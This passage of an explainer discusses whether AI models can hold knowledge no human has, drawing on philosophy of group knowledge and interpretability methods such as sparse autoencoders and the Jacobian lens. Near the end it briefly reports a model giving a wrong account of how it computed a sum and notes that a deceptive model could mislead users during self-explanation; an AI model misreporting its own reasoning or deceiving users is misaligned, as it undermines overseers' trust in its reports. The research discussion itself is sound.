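| What the best team could work out | depends on what somebody asks them | depends on how long they have |
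| What pooled knowledge implies or strongly suggests | not superhuman | superhuman |

The first standard is easy to meet. Nobody knows everything in a telephone directory, so by this standard the directory contains superhuman knowledge.

The second standard gives the least predictable results. A pharmacologist and a neurologist could answer in an afternoon if asked whether A might help against C. If asked to find any useful connection in science, they would face the 5 billion pairs of concepts in the invented literature described earlier, which would take about 46,000 working years at one minute per pair. Physicists arrived at entropy within 25 years of our imaginary machine's discovery, so a good team given that long would presumably have found it too. By this standard, a new concept can be less superhuman than a connection. Wood's claim about the unit distance problem, that the nine commentators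 would have found a counterexample if asked for one, is also about what a team could do.

Only the third standard gives a principled distinction between the two cases. The pooled knowledge of 1840 could not imply a statement about entropy, because physicists had neither the term nor a clear equivalent for it. Today's pooled knowledge contains both halves of the drug hypothesis. Neither it nor the machine's knowledge includes the fact that the drug works until somebody runs a trial, so the untested hypothesis is not yet knowledge. The unit distance proof is a clearer case because it needed no trial.

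Pooling also needs a rule for conflicts. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* gives the example of 99 prison guards. A third have good reason to think that only Alan is planning an escape, another third have equally good reason to think that only Bart is, and the rest think that only Chris is. All 99 believe that somebody is planning an escape. But if they vote on each prisoner separately, each is cleared by 66 votes to 33, so the group believes both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is. Keeping only the situations that every guard considers possible is no better, because there are none. Scientists often disagree in this way, and "humanity's pooled knowledge" has no definite content until somebody chooses a rule for handling such conflicts.

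### Results that no author can vouch for

The third standard assumes that humanity as a whole can know things. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know what none of its members knows.

The main example in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, which are very short-lived. The authors and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and about 50 more collecting data. Five groups then analysed the data and isolated 47 events from more than two million pictures. One group spent 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

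Hardwig reduced the problem to a chain of five people, named here for convenience. Ann knows one fact and Bob knows another. Carol trusts Ann and draws a conclusion from her fact. Dan trusts Bob and Carol, and combines what they tell him into a result. Eve takes Dan's word for it. If this is the only way to establish the result, does anybody know it? Hardwig thought we must accept one of two uncomfortable answers. Either Dan and Eve know it "vicariously", without having the evidence, or no individual knows it and only the five together can say "we know". He suggested that the second might be easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence.

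But in Hardwig's chain, Dan has drawn the conclusion. Without him, all the evidence would still exist, but nobody would believe the result. Hardwig's argument gives no reason to say that the others would still know it. He started from findings that everybody already treats as scientific knowledge and asked who knows them, whereas nobody has treated an unnoticed connection as a finding.

Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, argues that there can be collective knowledge without a collective knower. One case he discusses, from the philosopher Graham, is especially relevant to machines. A teacher who rejects evolution finds a fossil on a school trip. He is the first to work out what evolutionary theory implies about it, and he tells his pupils. He doesn't believe the conclusion, so he doesn't know it, and neither does anyone else. Yet the pupils seem to learn something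 true from him. According to Faulkner, this is because the teacher has correctly combined two things he does know, what the fossil looks like and what the theory implies about it.

A language model could be in the teacher's position. Whether a model believes anything is a hard question, but if Faulkner is right, it may not matter here. If both papers are correct and the model joins them correctly, a reader could come to know something that nobody knew before. She would still need grounds to trust the model's reasoning, and models often fail at this kind of task.

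### Published, then forgotten

Popper, whose view of written knowledge Swanson borrowed, counted theories, problems and arguments as knowledge that exists apart from anyone's mind. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he argued that a book of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints contains knowledge even if nobody ever looks up a number in it. He also included the unforeseen consequences of theories, such as the prime numbers, which people had to discover after they invented the whole numbers.

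On this view, a machine that finds the link between the drug and the disease is exploring something that people made, which supports calling the link human knowledge. But Popper's "objective knowledge" also includes false theories and unsolved problems, so a claim can belong to it without humanity knowing that the claim is true.

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, proposed a narrower account in 2010. Povich describes the two imaginary scientists at its centre in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Dr Q., a recluse, makes a discovery and dies without telling anyone, so she knew it but the scientific community never did. Dr N. publishes her discovery in a reputable journal. After her death everyone forgets it, but other scientists could still look it up. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows what Dr N. discovered, although no living person does. According to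 *Ross on Bird*, a review of a later book, Bird still holds that scientific knowledge does not depend only on what individuals know.

Bird holds that a group can know things only if it regularly produces statements, as science does in its journals. It must also have some way of filtering out false ones, such as peer review, and the statements must feed into what the group does or thinks next. The two halves of an unnoticed connection meet these conditions if they are in good journals, even if their authors are dead. The conclusion they support doesn't, because no journal has published it and no reviewer has checked it.

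Jennifer Lackey, who wrote the most prominent criticism of Bird's account, thinks it credits science with too much knowledge even in the case of Dr N. She compares the forgotten paper to an unopened letter on her desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. She is in a position to know about the crime, but she doesn't know until she reads the letter. She also argues that knowledge should make it reasonable to act. If regulators who have never heard of Dr N.'s discovery approve a drug that depends on it, they have only been lucky. And if nearly all scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found, it seems odd to say that science still knows she was right.

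Povich replies that acting on knowledge is different from acting in line with it. A person who knows something can still do the right thing for an unrelated reason. If an automatic system retrieved Dr N.'s result, checked its statistics and recommended the drug because of it, the community would be acting on what it knows. As for the letter, Povich thinks a forgotten paper is more like a memory that somebody has not called to mind. We don't usually say that a person stops knowing her address when she is thinking about something else.

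Even if this reply is right, it doesn't apply to an unnoticed connection, because a memory has to record something and there is no record of a conclusion that nobody has drawn.

### Three police officers

Another of Lackey's examples is much closer to an unnoticed connection. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second officer, who lives next door to the Smiths, saw Jimmy leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt but doesn't know that he is missing. A third, on patrol, saw a boy in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. None of the officers has spoken to the others about what they know, but together their information makes it likely that the boy seen on patrol was Jimmy. The T-shirt is what Swanson would have called a bridging term.

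Lackey takes Bird's account to imply that the police department knows where Jimmy was, since the information was accessible to its members. She finds this implausible. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, largely agree with Bird but accept Lackey's verdict on this case. If one person knew all three facts but never put them together, we wouldn't say they knew the conclusion, and the same is true of the department. It may still deserve blame, because a police force ought to have a way of combining such reports.

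They then change the story so that every officer has to send reports to a central computer, which combines them, switches on a light and prints the conclusion. A clerk gives the print-out to the mayor without reading it. Hiller and Randall hold that in this version the department knows, although none of its members do. If the computer breaks down, the department doesn't know, even though every officer has the same thoughts in both versions. They think group knowledge depends on whether the group has a working structure for producing that kind of knowledge.

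Another of their examples is a society whose 1,000 members each memorise a different thousand digits of pi. Together they know the first million digits, but they would lose that knowledge if they lost their list of who comes after whom, even if nobody forgot a digit. The researchers who studied fish oil and those who studied Raynaud's syndrome had no such list.

On this view, if scientists made a language model a regular part of how they combine and check findings, a connection it found could be scientific knowledge as soon as the checking was complete, even if nobody had read it. A human institution would then know it with the help of a device, and there would be no stage at which only the machine knew it. OpenAI's unread manuscripts already raise the question of whether unread results can count as knowledge. Those with a computer-checked proof have a better claim to be part of mathematical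 knowledge, but only if mathematicians accept such checks as part of how their subject works.

Others would resist this conclusion. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* defends a weaker view, that a group's knowledge can be more than the sum of its members' knowledge but still depends on features of those members. On this view, an unread print-out would presumably add nothing to what the group knows. The article in The Philosophers' Magazine takes a similar middle position on justified group belief. It requires at least some members, perhaps a good share of those with authority over the subject, to have a justified belief themselves, and their reasons to be consistent with each other.

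Bird, Lackey and their defenders disagree about forgotten papers and unread print-outs, but their accounts lead to much the same conclusion that a group doesn't yet know about a connection no person or device has drawn.

### If it follows, do people already know it?

One could also argue that joining scattered knowledge does not count as superhuman knowledge. Suppose people know that A lowers B and that high B causes C. If these facts, with whatever else people know, imply that A helps against C, then humanity already knew this, and the machine has added no new knowledge.

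Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, gives the most attractive example for this side. The founder of a lemonade company protects her recipe with a password and divides it among her employees. With three employees, she might tell the first that the password begins with K, the second that if the first character is K, the next is 7, and the third that if the second character is 7, the last is Q. None of them can tell what the last character is alone, but their combined information implies that it is Q. Koscholke thinks the group knows the password. If the employees sat in a closed room and answered written questions, someone outside could not distinguish them from a single person who knew it.

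The example is persuasive partly because the employees know that they hold pieces of one password, and therefore know whom to ask. The founder set up the group for this purpose, and it has what Hiller and Randall call a suitable structure. The pharmacologist and the neurologist have no such structure and have never heard of each other.

Koscholke also argues more generally that people can know a consequence of what they already know without having considered it. For example, if you know that today is Thursday, you also know that today is Thursday or it is raining in Lima, even if that sentence has never crossed your mind. He thinks the same is true of groups, but he does not regard any of these arguments as conclusive.

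If we extend this to every consequence, as standard epistemic logic does, every theorem counts as known. The counterexample about unit distances would have been human knowledge long before a model found it, and no human or machine could discover anything in mathematics by proving it. The rules of chess allow only a finite number of games, so they determine the best result each side can force from any position. A beginner who had just learned the rules would therefore know everything that AlphaZero knows and more, and the region M − H would be empty. An argument that makes AlphaZero's play ordinary human knowledge is a poor reason to say that humanity already knew about the drug.

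In the logicians' sense, humanity implicitly knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, including these things. But this is equally true of every theorem, so calling the knowledge implicit doesn't remove the difference between having the premises and having the conclusion.

One fix is to count a consequence as known only if people could reach it with little effort. This handles the sentence about Thursday, which people can reach in one trivial step. But the limit has to apply to the total effort, not the effort of each step. If people counted as knowing whatever follows in one easy step from what they know, we could apply the rule repeatedly until every theorem counted as known.

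The kind of effort matters too:

| Conclusion | Finding the right premises | Drawing the conclusion | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may help against C | very hard unless somebody suggests the pair | minutes | a clinical trial |
| The two prime factors of a 600-digit number | nothing to find, since the number is enough | can take longer than anyone could wait | a moment |
| The best move in a difficult chess position | nothing to find, since players know the rules | too many continuations to examine them all | often impossible to do completely |

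If we count only the effort of drawing the conclusion, humanity more or less knows about the drug but doesn't know the factors of the large number. (Much internet encryption relies on nobody being able to work out such factors.) If we also count the effort of finding the premises, humanity doesn't know about the drug either. It seems right to count that effort, because most of the work in Swanson's discoveries was finding two literatures that belonged together, and drawing the conclusion from them was easy.

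Another repair is to require accessibility, so that people know a consequence only if those who need it can get at it. But access to both papers on the drug, which any good medical library provides, doesn't help a reader who has no reason to request them together. Similarly, in the case of the missing boy, a colleague could have interviewed all three officers. Accessibility isn't necessary either. Koscholke quotes Bird's remark that in 1945 the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb, although the knowledge was secret and far from accessible. Bird concluded that what matters is whether knowledge can play a part in the group's decisions, and that accessibility is just the usual way for it to do so. A connection that nobody has drawn can't yet play a part in those decisions.

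So the argument from consequence works only with a limit on effort, and even then it shows just that the easiest connections were nearly known already.

### A library, a market or a mind?

Some people would reject the question. In a 2025 *Science* article, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to treat them as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking whether a model knows more than humans do makes as little sense as asking whether a printing press does.

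This view explains several cases. A model resembles a very good reference library when it beats every specialist by drawing on each one's strengths, finds a forgotten solution to one of Erdős's problems, or presents somebody's earlier method as its own. The view also credits the people who wrote the text, who often deserve it.

A library, however, does not write sentences that nobody has written before, and a model does. The comparison with markets copes better with this. In Hayek's example, the price of tin reflects what thousands of people know, and it is a new piece of information that none of them supplied. Someone who holds the cultural-technology view can therefore accept that a model produced a connection nobody had drawn. What she will deny is that there is now a superhuman knower. We say that people know about bacteria thanks to the microscope, and we don't say that the microscope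 knows about them. (Evans, for one, clearly does not think that such technologies can only repeat what people have noticed, since he and Sourati built a system to look for the hypotheses that scientists are least likely to reach.)

The view fits less well when a model learns from something other than people's writing, as AlphaZero did and as language models now partly do. A model that learns from its own games, or from having its answers checked, is not learning other people's knowledge, although people chose the tasks and wrote the checks. The unit distance proof, whoever or whatever found it, also took a long chain of reasoning that goes well beyond retrieving and summarising text. We can still call a model that learns or reasons this way a technology, but the label no longer identifies whose knowledge the model gives access to.

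### Is combination a lesser kind of discovery?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden considered recombining old ideas a form of creativity, which people who deny that connections are superhuman sometimes dispute. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, she distinguished three kinds. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploration works out what an existing style or system of rules allows. Transformation changes the system, so that people can have ideas that were impossible within the old one. One of her examples of transformation is August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

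An unnoticed connection is a combination in Boden's sense, and a new concept usually involves a transformation. Her scheme also covers cases that fit neither description well. Much of AlphaZero's chess is exploration, because the program discovered what the rules allow without changing them. The unit distance proof is probably both combination and exploration. It joined ideas from different fields, but it also required working out how much number fields of growing degree could achieve.

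Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A student who rediscovers a theorem has been creative only in the first way. This distinction is separate from her three kinds of creativity. A transformation can be new only to the person who undergoes it, and a model's discovery can be a mere combination and still be something no human had ever thought of.

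She also expected judging the quality of new ideas to be harder for AI than producing them. This fits literature-based discovery, where programs have generated far more candidates than anyone could use. Finding a valuable combination among billions of worthless ones takes judgment, and a machine that did this reliably would have an ability no person has, even if each discovery looked simple afterwards.

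### What each answer commits one to

Someone who compares machines with individuals can call a connection superhuman as soon as a machine has established it. By that standard, the physicists' paper was also superhuman, and so is a good encyclopedia. Used this way, the word doesn't imply that people could not have made the connection without the machine, and it stops applying once the machine has taught the connection to one person.

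Comparing machines with teams requires specifying the team, its time limit, the tools it may use and what it is told at the start. A team told only to find something useful may be unable to find a connection that would be trivial for a team told where to look. The answer will also change with time, because fewer of this year's results will count as superhuman if the team may use last year's language models. Of the three standards, this one is the most informative about what machines add, but also the most expensive to apply.

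If superhuman knowledge must go beyond what humanity collectively knows, new concepts and new observations qualify, but most unnoticed connections between known facts do not. Taken strictly, this standard also excludes every proof and every chess move, since they follow from known axioms and rules, and hardly anyone will accept that. We can avoid this problem by excluding only conclusions that people could derive from pooled knowledge with limited effort. But if that effort includes finding the relevant premises, the standard becomes hard to distinguish from asking what a team of people could work out.

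An unnoticed connection that has passed its tests is usually more accurately described as "new to humanity" than as "superhuman". "New to humanity" implies that nobody had drawn the conclusion, not that nobody could have. Those who would rather credit the people behind the text can accept this description too. But if they credit those people with a model's successes, they should also hold them partly responsible for its failures, such as when a model joins two papers and one of them is wrong.

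## How could interpretability find unnoticed connections inside a language model?

Researchers looking inside a language model for an unnoticed connection could find a feature that is active on texts from two separate literatures, which suggests that the model represents something the literatures share. They could also find a bridging term that the model computes on the way to an answer but doesn't write down. They can't find a link that the model has never computed, and the experiments with invented couples suggest that networks often contain only the two facts that the link would connect.

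A researcher can therefore either look for the shared item B and work out the conclusion herself, or give the model an input that leads it to compute the conclusion and examine the activations as it does.

### Splitting an activation into features

The first option requires a list of what the model represents, and the single numbers in an activation don't provide one. The same number can be high for texts about proteins and for texts about roads. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that gets around this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

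x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation and b is a constant. The directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every text, and each z measures how strongly the matching feature is present in a given text. There can be more directions than numbers in x, but for any one text nearly all the z's are zero. The reasoning is that a library covers many subjects but a single sentence covers only a few of them.

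Training adjusts the directions to make the squared distance between x and the sum x̂, ‖x − x̂‖², as small as possible. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit the number of terms in the sum: adding a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), to the error, or keeping only the K largest z's and setting the rest to zero. Nobody specifies the directions in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. They usually have a language model compare texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak.

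In an invented example, each activation has three numbers and the autoencoder has learned four directions: (1, 0, 0) for drugs, (0, 1, 0) for brain disease, (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the protein B, and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for road traffic. The autoencoder may use at most two directions for each text, and b is zero.

| Text | Activation | Drugs | Brain disease | Protein B | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
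| Pharmacology paper | (3.8, 0.1, 2.4) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neurology paper | (1.2, 4.0, 1.6) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic report | (0, 3.0, 4.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the pharmacology paper, the sum is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.8, 0, 2.4). This differs from the activation by 0.1 in one number, so the squared error is 0.01. The feature for protein B is active on both medical papers, although neither cites the other, and it could be active on both even if they used different names for the protein. The overlap can't be seen from any single number in the activation. For example, the third number is highest for the traffic report, which has nothing to do with the protein.

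Without the limit of two features, the autoencoder could also represent the neurology activation exactly as 1.2 parts drugs, 2.8 parts brain disease and 2 parts road traffic, which leaves out the protein.

### From shared features to candidates

A search for unnoticed connections could use such features as follows:

1. Run papers from many fields through a model and record which features are active on each.
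2. Keep the features that are unusually common in two fields whose papers seldom cite each other.
3. For each of these features, collect the papers on both sides and extract what they claim about B.
4. Remove any pair of claims that somebody has already linked in print, searching under every known name for A, B and C.
5. Rank the remaining pairs.
6. Have experts read from the top of the list, and test the best candidates.

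This is close to Swanson's procedure, but with features in place of title words. It should work better when a protein has two names or when two literatures use the same word differently.

Step 2 needs a measure of "unusually common", because many features are active on nearly all scientific writing. One simple measure divides the smaller of the feature's two shares by its share of all texts:

score = min(p₁, p₂) / p.

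With invented figures, a feature for scholarly citations scores far lower than the one for the protein:

| Feature | Pharmacology texts (p₁) | Neurology texts (p₂) | All texts (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in a scientific paper | 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Protein B | 2% | 3% | 0.01% | 200 |

A high score identifies a subject that two fields share, but not how their findings connect. The protein feature could be equally active on "A lowers B" and "A has no effect on B", so a person or a machine still has to read the papers. The base-rate problem also remains, since most shared subjects won't yield a useful connection. The autoencoder may also have no feature for the protein. An autoencoder with a thousand features can separate broad topics, but it would probably need far more to represent individual proteins.

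### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Researchers have used part of this procedure on other kinds of text. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for features that predict some measured outcome. One of their data sets came from the website Upworthy, which had shown its readers different headlines for the same article at random and recorded which headline got more clicks. The method has three steps:

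1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that reduces most coefficients to zero. Increase the penalty until only the desired number of features remains.
3. Show GPT-4o texts in which a remaining feature is strong and texts in which it is weak, and have it describe the difference in words. The description becomes the hypothesis.

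One hypothesis was that headlines get more clicks if they mention somebody being surprised or shocked, and another was that they get fewer if they ask the reader a direct question.

The last step can go wrong, because a feature may predict clicks while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature, and let Ŝ be the same difference for texts that do and do not fit the description. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

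|Ŝ − S| ≤ (1 − m) / q.

Here m measures how well the feature and the description match. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts with the feature that fit the description, and the share of texts fitting the description that have the feature. q is the smaller of the share of all texts that lack the feature and the share that don't fit the description. Suppose a feature separates texts by 0.30, m is 0.9, and the feature and the description each apply to a tenth of texts, so q is 0.9. The loss is then at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the description separates texts by at least 0.19.

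The researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three data sets: the headlines, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by members of the US Congress. They then tested all 60 on texts they had held back, and 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. HypoGeniC, the method that got 20, shows examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

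Some of the hypotheses added to what specialists had found. For the Congressional speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. A prediction from these phrases alone rated a random Republican speech as more likely to be Republican than a random Democratic one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 74%.

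These results are good evidence that sparse autoencoders can pick out useful patterns, but those patterns are not unnoticed connections inside a language model. The link between surprise and clicks came from Upworthy's records of what readers did, and the autoencoder only supplied a convenient list of things to count. The method also needs an outcome to predict. Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, decided which held-back texts fitted each description.

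Larger searches also need stricter tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 false hypotheses would produce one false positive on average, so Movva and colleagues divided the threshold by 20. Without such a correction, a search through ten million features would produce half a million false positives. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore pairs large-scale hypothesis generation with testing on the same scale.

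### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Sparse autoencoders had a poor reputation by then because they had failed to beat simpler methods in large comparisons. In one, researchers tried to detect 113 properties of texts, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Detectors that used autoencoder features did no better than detectors trained directly on the model's activations. In another, prompting a model to write about a particular subject worked better than strengthening the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give this research lower priority.

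Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all involve concepts the researcher had already chosen. Someone who knows what she wants can train a detector for it, and using the autoencoder instead can lose information because its sum only approximates the activation. A detector doesn't help someone who can't say what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder gives her a list of features to examine. An unreliable feature also does less damage in a search, because once the researcher has a description, she can check it against the texts without using the feature again.

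The argument is persuasive within its scope, although one of its two main success stories is HypotheSAEs, which several of the same people developed. That scope is narrower than the phrase "unknown concepts" suggests. In a footnote, Peng and colleagues explain that they call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to her question. She may already understand the concept, as everyone understands surprise. Such a concept is not new, and finding it does not necessarily reveal an unnoticed connection. None of their examples links two scientific literatures.

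### Reading the step between question and answer

Researchers can also examine a model's activations while it answers a question. Anthropic did this in its 2025 work on circuit tracing, which follows how features affect each other from layer to layer. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

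In July 2026 the company described a more direct way to read such intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

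J = average of ∂(final layer) / ∂(this layer).

For a new activation h, the product Jh estimates what h would contribute to the final layer in a typical context. The model's usual output step turns this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words form a readable list. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it is about to write in one sentence.

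Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list partway through the layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the model used the intermediate term to reach its answer. When they removed the most active of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps without writing them down. The patterns that the lens reads therefore seem to be a good place to look for bridging terms.

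A researcher who suspects that drug A helps against disease C could ask a model about it and use the lens to see which terms appear in between. If the protein is among them, she has a mechanism to investigate. But she has already supplied both the drug and the disease, as in the closed form of literature-based discovery.

A researcher might be able to supply only one end of the connection. They would have a model read the pharmacologist's paper without asking it a question, then list the words that the lens shows but the paper doesn't contain. Most would be obvious associations, but a word from a distant field might be worth following up. In similar examples from Anthropic, the lens showed a protein's biological function when a model read the protein as a raw sequence of letters, and "ERROR" when it read a program with a bug that nobody had mentioned. However, the researchers presumably recognised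 the protein's function because they already knew it.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that a model's vocabulary covers with a single token. Many technical terms take several tokens, although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. The lens's word lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The lists also don't show how the words are related, so "viscosity" could appear whether the model was representing a rise or a fall in viscosity. Anthropic tested the lens on its own models, but it has released code that outsiders can use on open models.

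### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Looking inside a model is useful only if what it contains doesn't always appear in its output. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this was true of three open models, using factual questions. For each question, they measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one across many pairs. One score was the probability that the model gave to the text of the answer, and the other came from a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

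The classifier did 40% better on average, in relative terms. In some cases it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never gave that answer when asked 1,000 times.

This advantage of interpretability applies to ranking answers rather than thinking of them. The researchers supplied the candidates, and they needed questions with known answers to train the classifier. To look for unnoticed connections, the method would need a list of possible links to score. A classifier trained on textbook facts might have learned only to recognise statements that resemble them, and it would then give low scores to the unfamiliar links that matter most.

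### New words for a model's concepts

Interpretability researchers usually describe what they find in ordinary language, and some of them think this is a mistake. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines divide up the world differently from people. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single number in a network that OpenAI researchers found to track whether a text was positive or negative. Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the network's version of sentiment matches theirs, and a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't.

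They concede that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but reply that people could hardly discuss houses if they had to describe one every time. This is an argument that new words are convenient, not that machines have concepts no description could convey.

In a later experiment, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) invented new words and asked a model what they meant. They added each word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small open model with about 4 billion adjustable values. They adjusted only the list of numbers representing the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a request for the kind of answer the new word described, followed by a response with that property, such as being one sentence long or flattering the user.

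The researchers then asked the model to describe the new word or give synonyms for it. To check a description, they replaced the word with it and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal responses and the training examples each version reproduced, averaged over seven properties.

| What the request contained | Share of the difference reproduced |
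|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's own answers | 83% |
| The best single synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, made no sense to people but still worked. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, the model generated the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from the same company, from 37 sentences to 4.

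These synonyms suggest that a strange word in a model's description can carry information, so researchers shouldn't automatically discard it, though it can also be an error. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught a different model a new word for child-friendly answers. When they asked the model what the word meant, it occasionally made up other words, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the taught word, which the model had never seen in a response.

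In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the property first and then wrote or generated examples of it, which isn't possible for a connection nobody has noticed. One could instead combine the two methods by collecting texts on which an unexplained feature is active, teaching the model a word for whatever the texts have in common, and asking it what the word means. The replacement test would then show whether the description was good.

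### Letting the model teach

Conversation could also help a person learn what a model represents. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should actively help explain itself. Over a long conversation, it would track what the user knows and what confuses her, and choose its explanations accordingly. They imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond her ability.

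If an unnoticed connection links a drug to a disease, such a model could explain the disease to the pharmacologist and the drug to the neurologist, starting from what each already knows. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether a user has learned something by asking her to predict how the model will judge new examples. In chess, she would predict its moves. In medicine, correct predictions would show that she had understood the model's claim, but the claim could still be false.

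The paper is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. It also acknowledges that the approach relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model would be well placed to mislead its user, since it would have information about what she didn't understand. Even a cooperative model may give a wrong account of itself. Using circuit tracing, Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools.

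Kim and colleagues suggest altering a model's internal state during the conversation and checking whether its explanations stay consistent. The Jacobian lens would make this fairly easy in simple cases. If a model's explanation is that A should help because it lowers B, a researcher can replace its internal pattern for B and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way.

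### Models trained on biological data

Models trained on biological data give researchers a better chance of finding something new. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from sentences. Peng and colleagues describe how Etowah Adams and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on such models and found features that predict properties like thermostability, a protein's ability to withstand heat. The features suggest hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines what it does.

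Studying a protein model's features resembles the search for new ideas in AlphaZero's chess more than it resembles Swanson's work. The model learned from proteins rather than papers, so a feature may correspond to a regularity that appears in no paper. Such a finding would be a new observation rather than an unnoticed connection between published claims. Biologists also have an advantage in checking the result, because they can make the protein and heat it.

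### What would make a connection worth reporting?

A link between two scientific literatures has no score comparable to a headline's clicks or a protein's melting temperature. A program can therefore produce a long list of shared features but cannot rank them by value.

Researchers could use past clinical trials to label pairs of drugs and diseases by whether the drug helped, then select the features that predict success. But scientists only run trials on pairs that somebody already suspects, so the data would be of little use for pairs that nobody has considered. The features might also reflect how much attention a disease gets. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that the selection step accounts for other variables that the researcher names. This could correct for differences in attention, but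 it can't make up for the missing trials.

Researchers could also look for disagreement within the model. Following Gekhman's method, they could train a classifier on the model's activations to estimate how likely each link is, then rank links by how far that estimate exceeds the likelihood implied by the model's answers. The model might have partly computed the top-ranked links without ever stating them. These links might equally be the classifier's mistakes, so researchers would have to test a sample to find out.

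### What a label can leave out

Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts. Eighty are about delays that build up in queues, and the other 20 are about blood flow in small arteries. A language model asked to name the feature will probably write "delays in queues". That label fits 80% of the texts, so it would pass many quality tests, but a researcher who sees only the label won't learn about the arteries. Those 20 texts may be the interesting ones, because they suggest that the model being studied represents two unrelated subjects in the same way.

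The usual procedure makes this problem worse because it favours features that existing words describe well. HypotheSAEs, for example, generates several labels for each feature and keeps the one that best matches the feature's activity, which is sensible when the aim is to predict clicks. Researchers looking for unnoticed connections should keep the texts that don't fit the label and show them to a specialist. Many of these texts will be noise, because autoencoders also learn features that mix subjects for no good reason.

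### Checking, when each specialist can judge only one part

Kim and colleagues point out that much of what a model might teach could be beyond the person talking to it, which makes it difficult to check directly. With an unnoticed connection, the pharmacologist can judge whether A lowers B, and the neurologist can judge whether high B causes C, but the conclusion linking A to C can be false even if both experts approve their halves.

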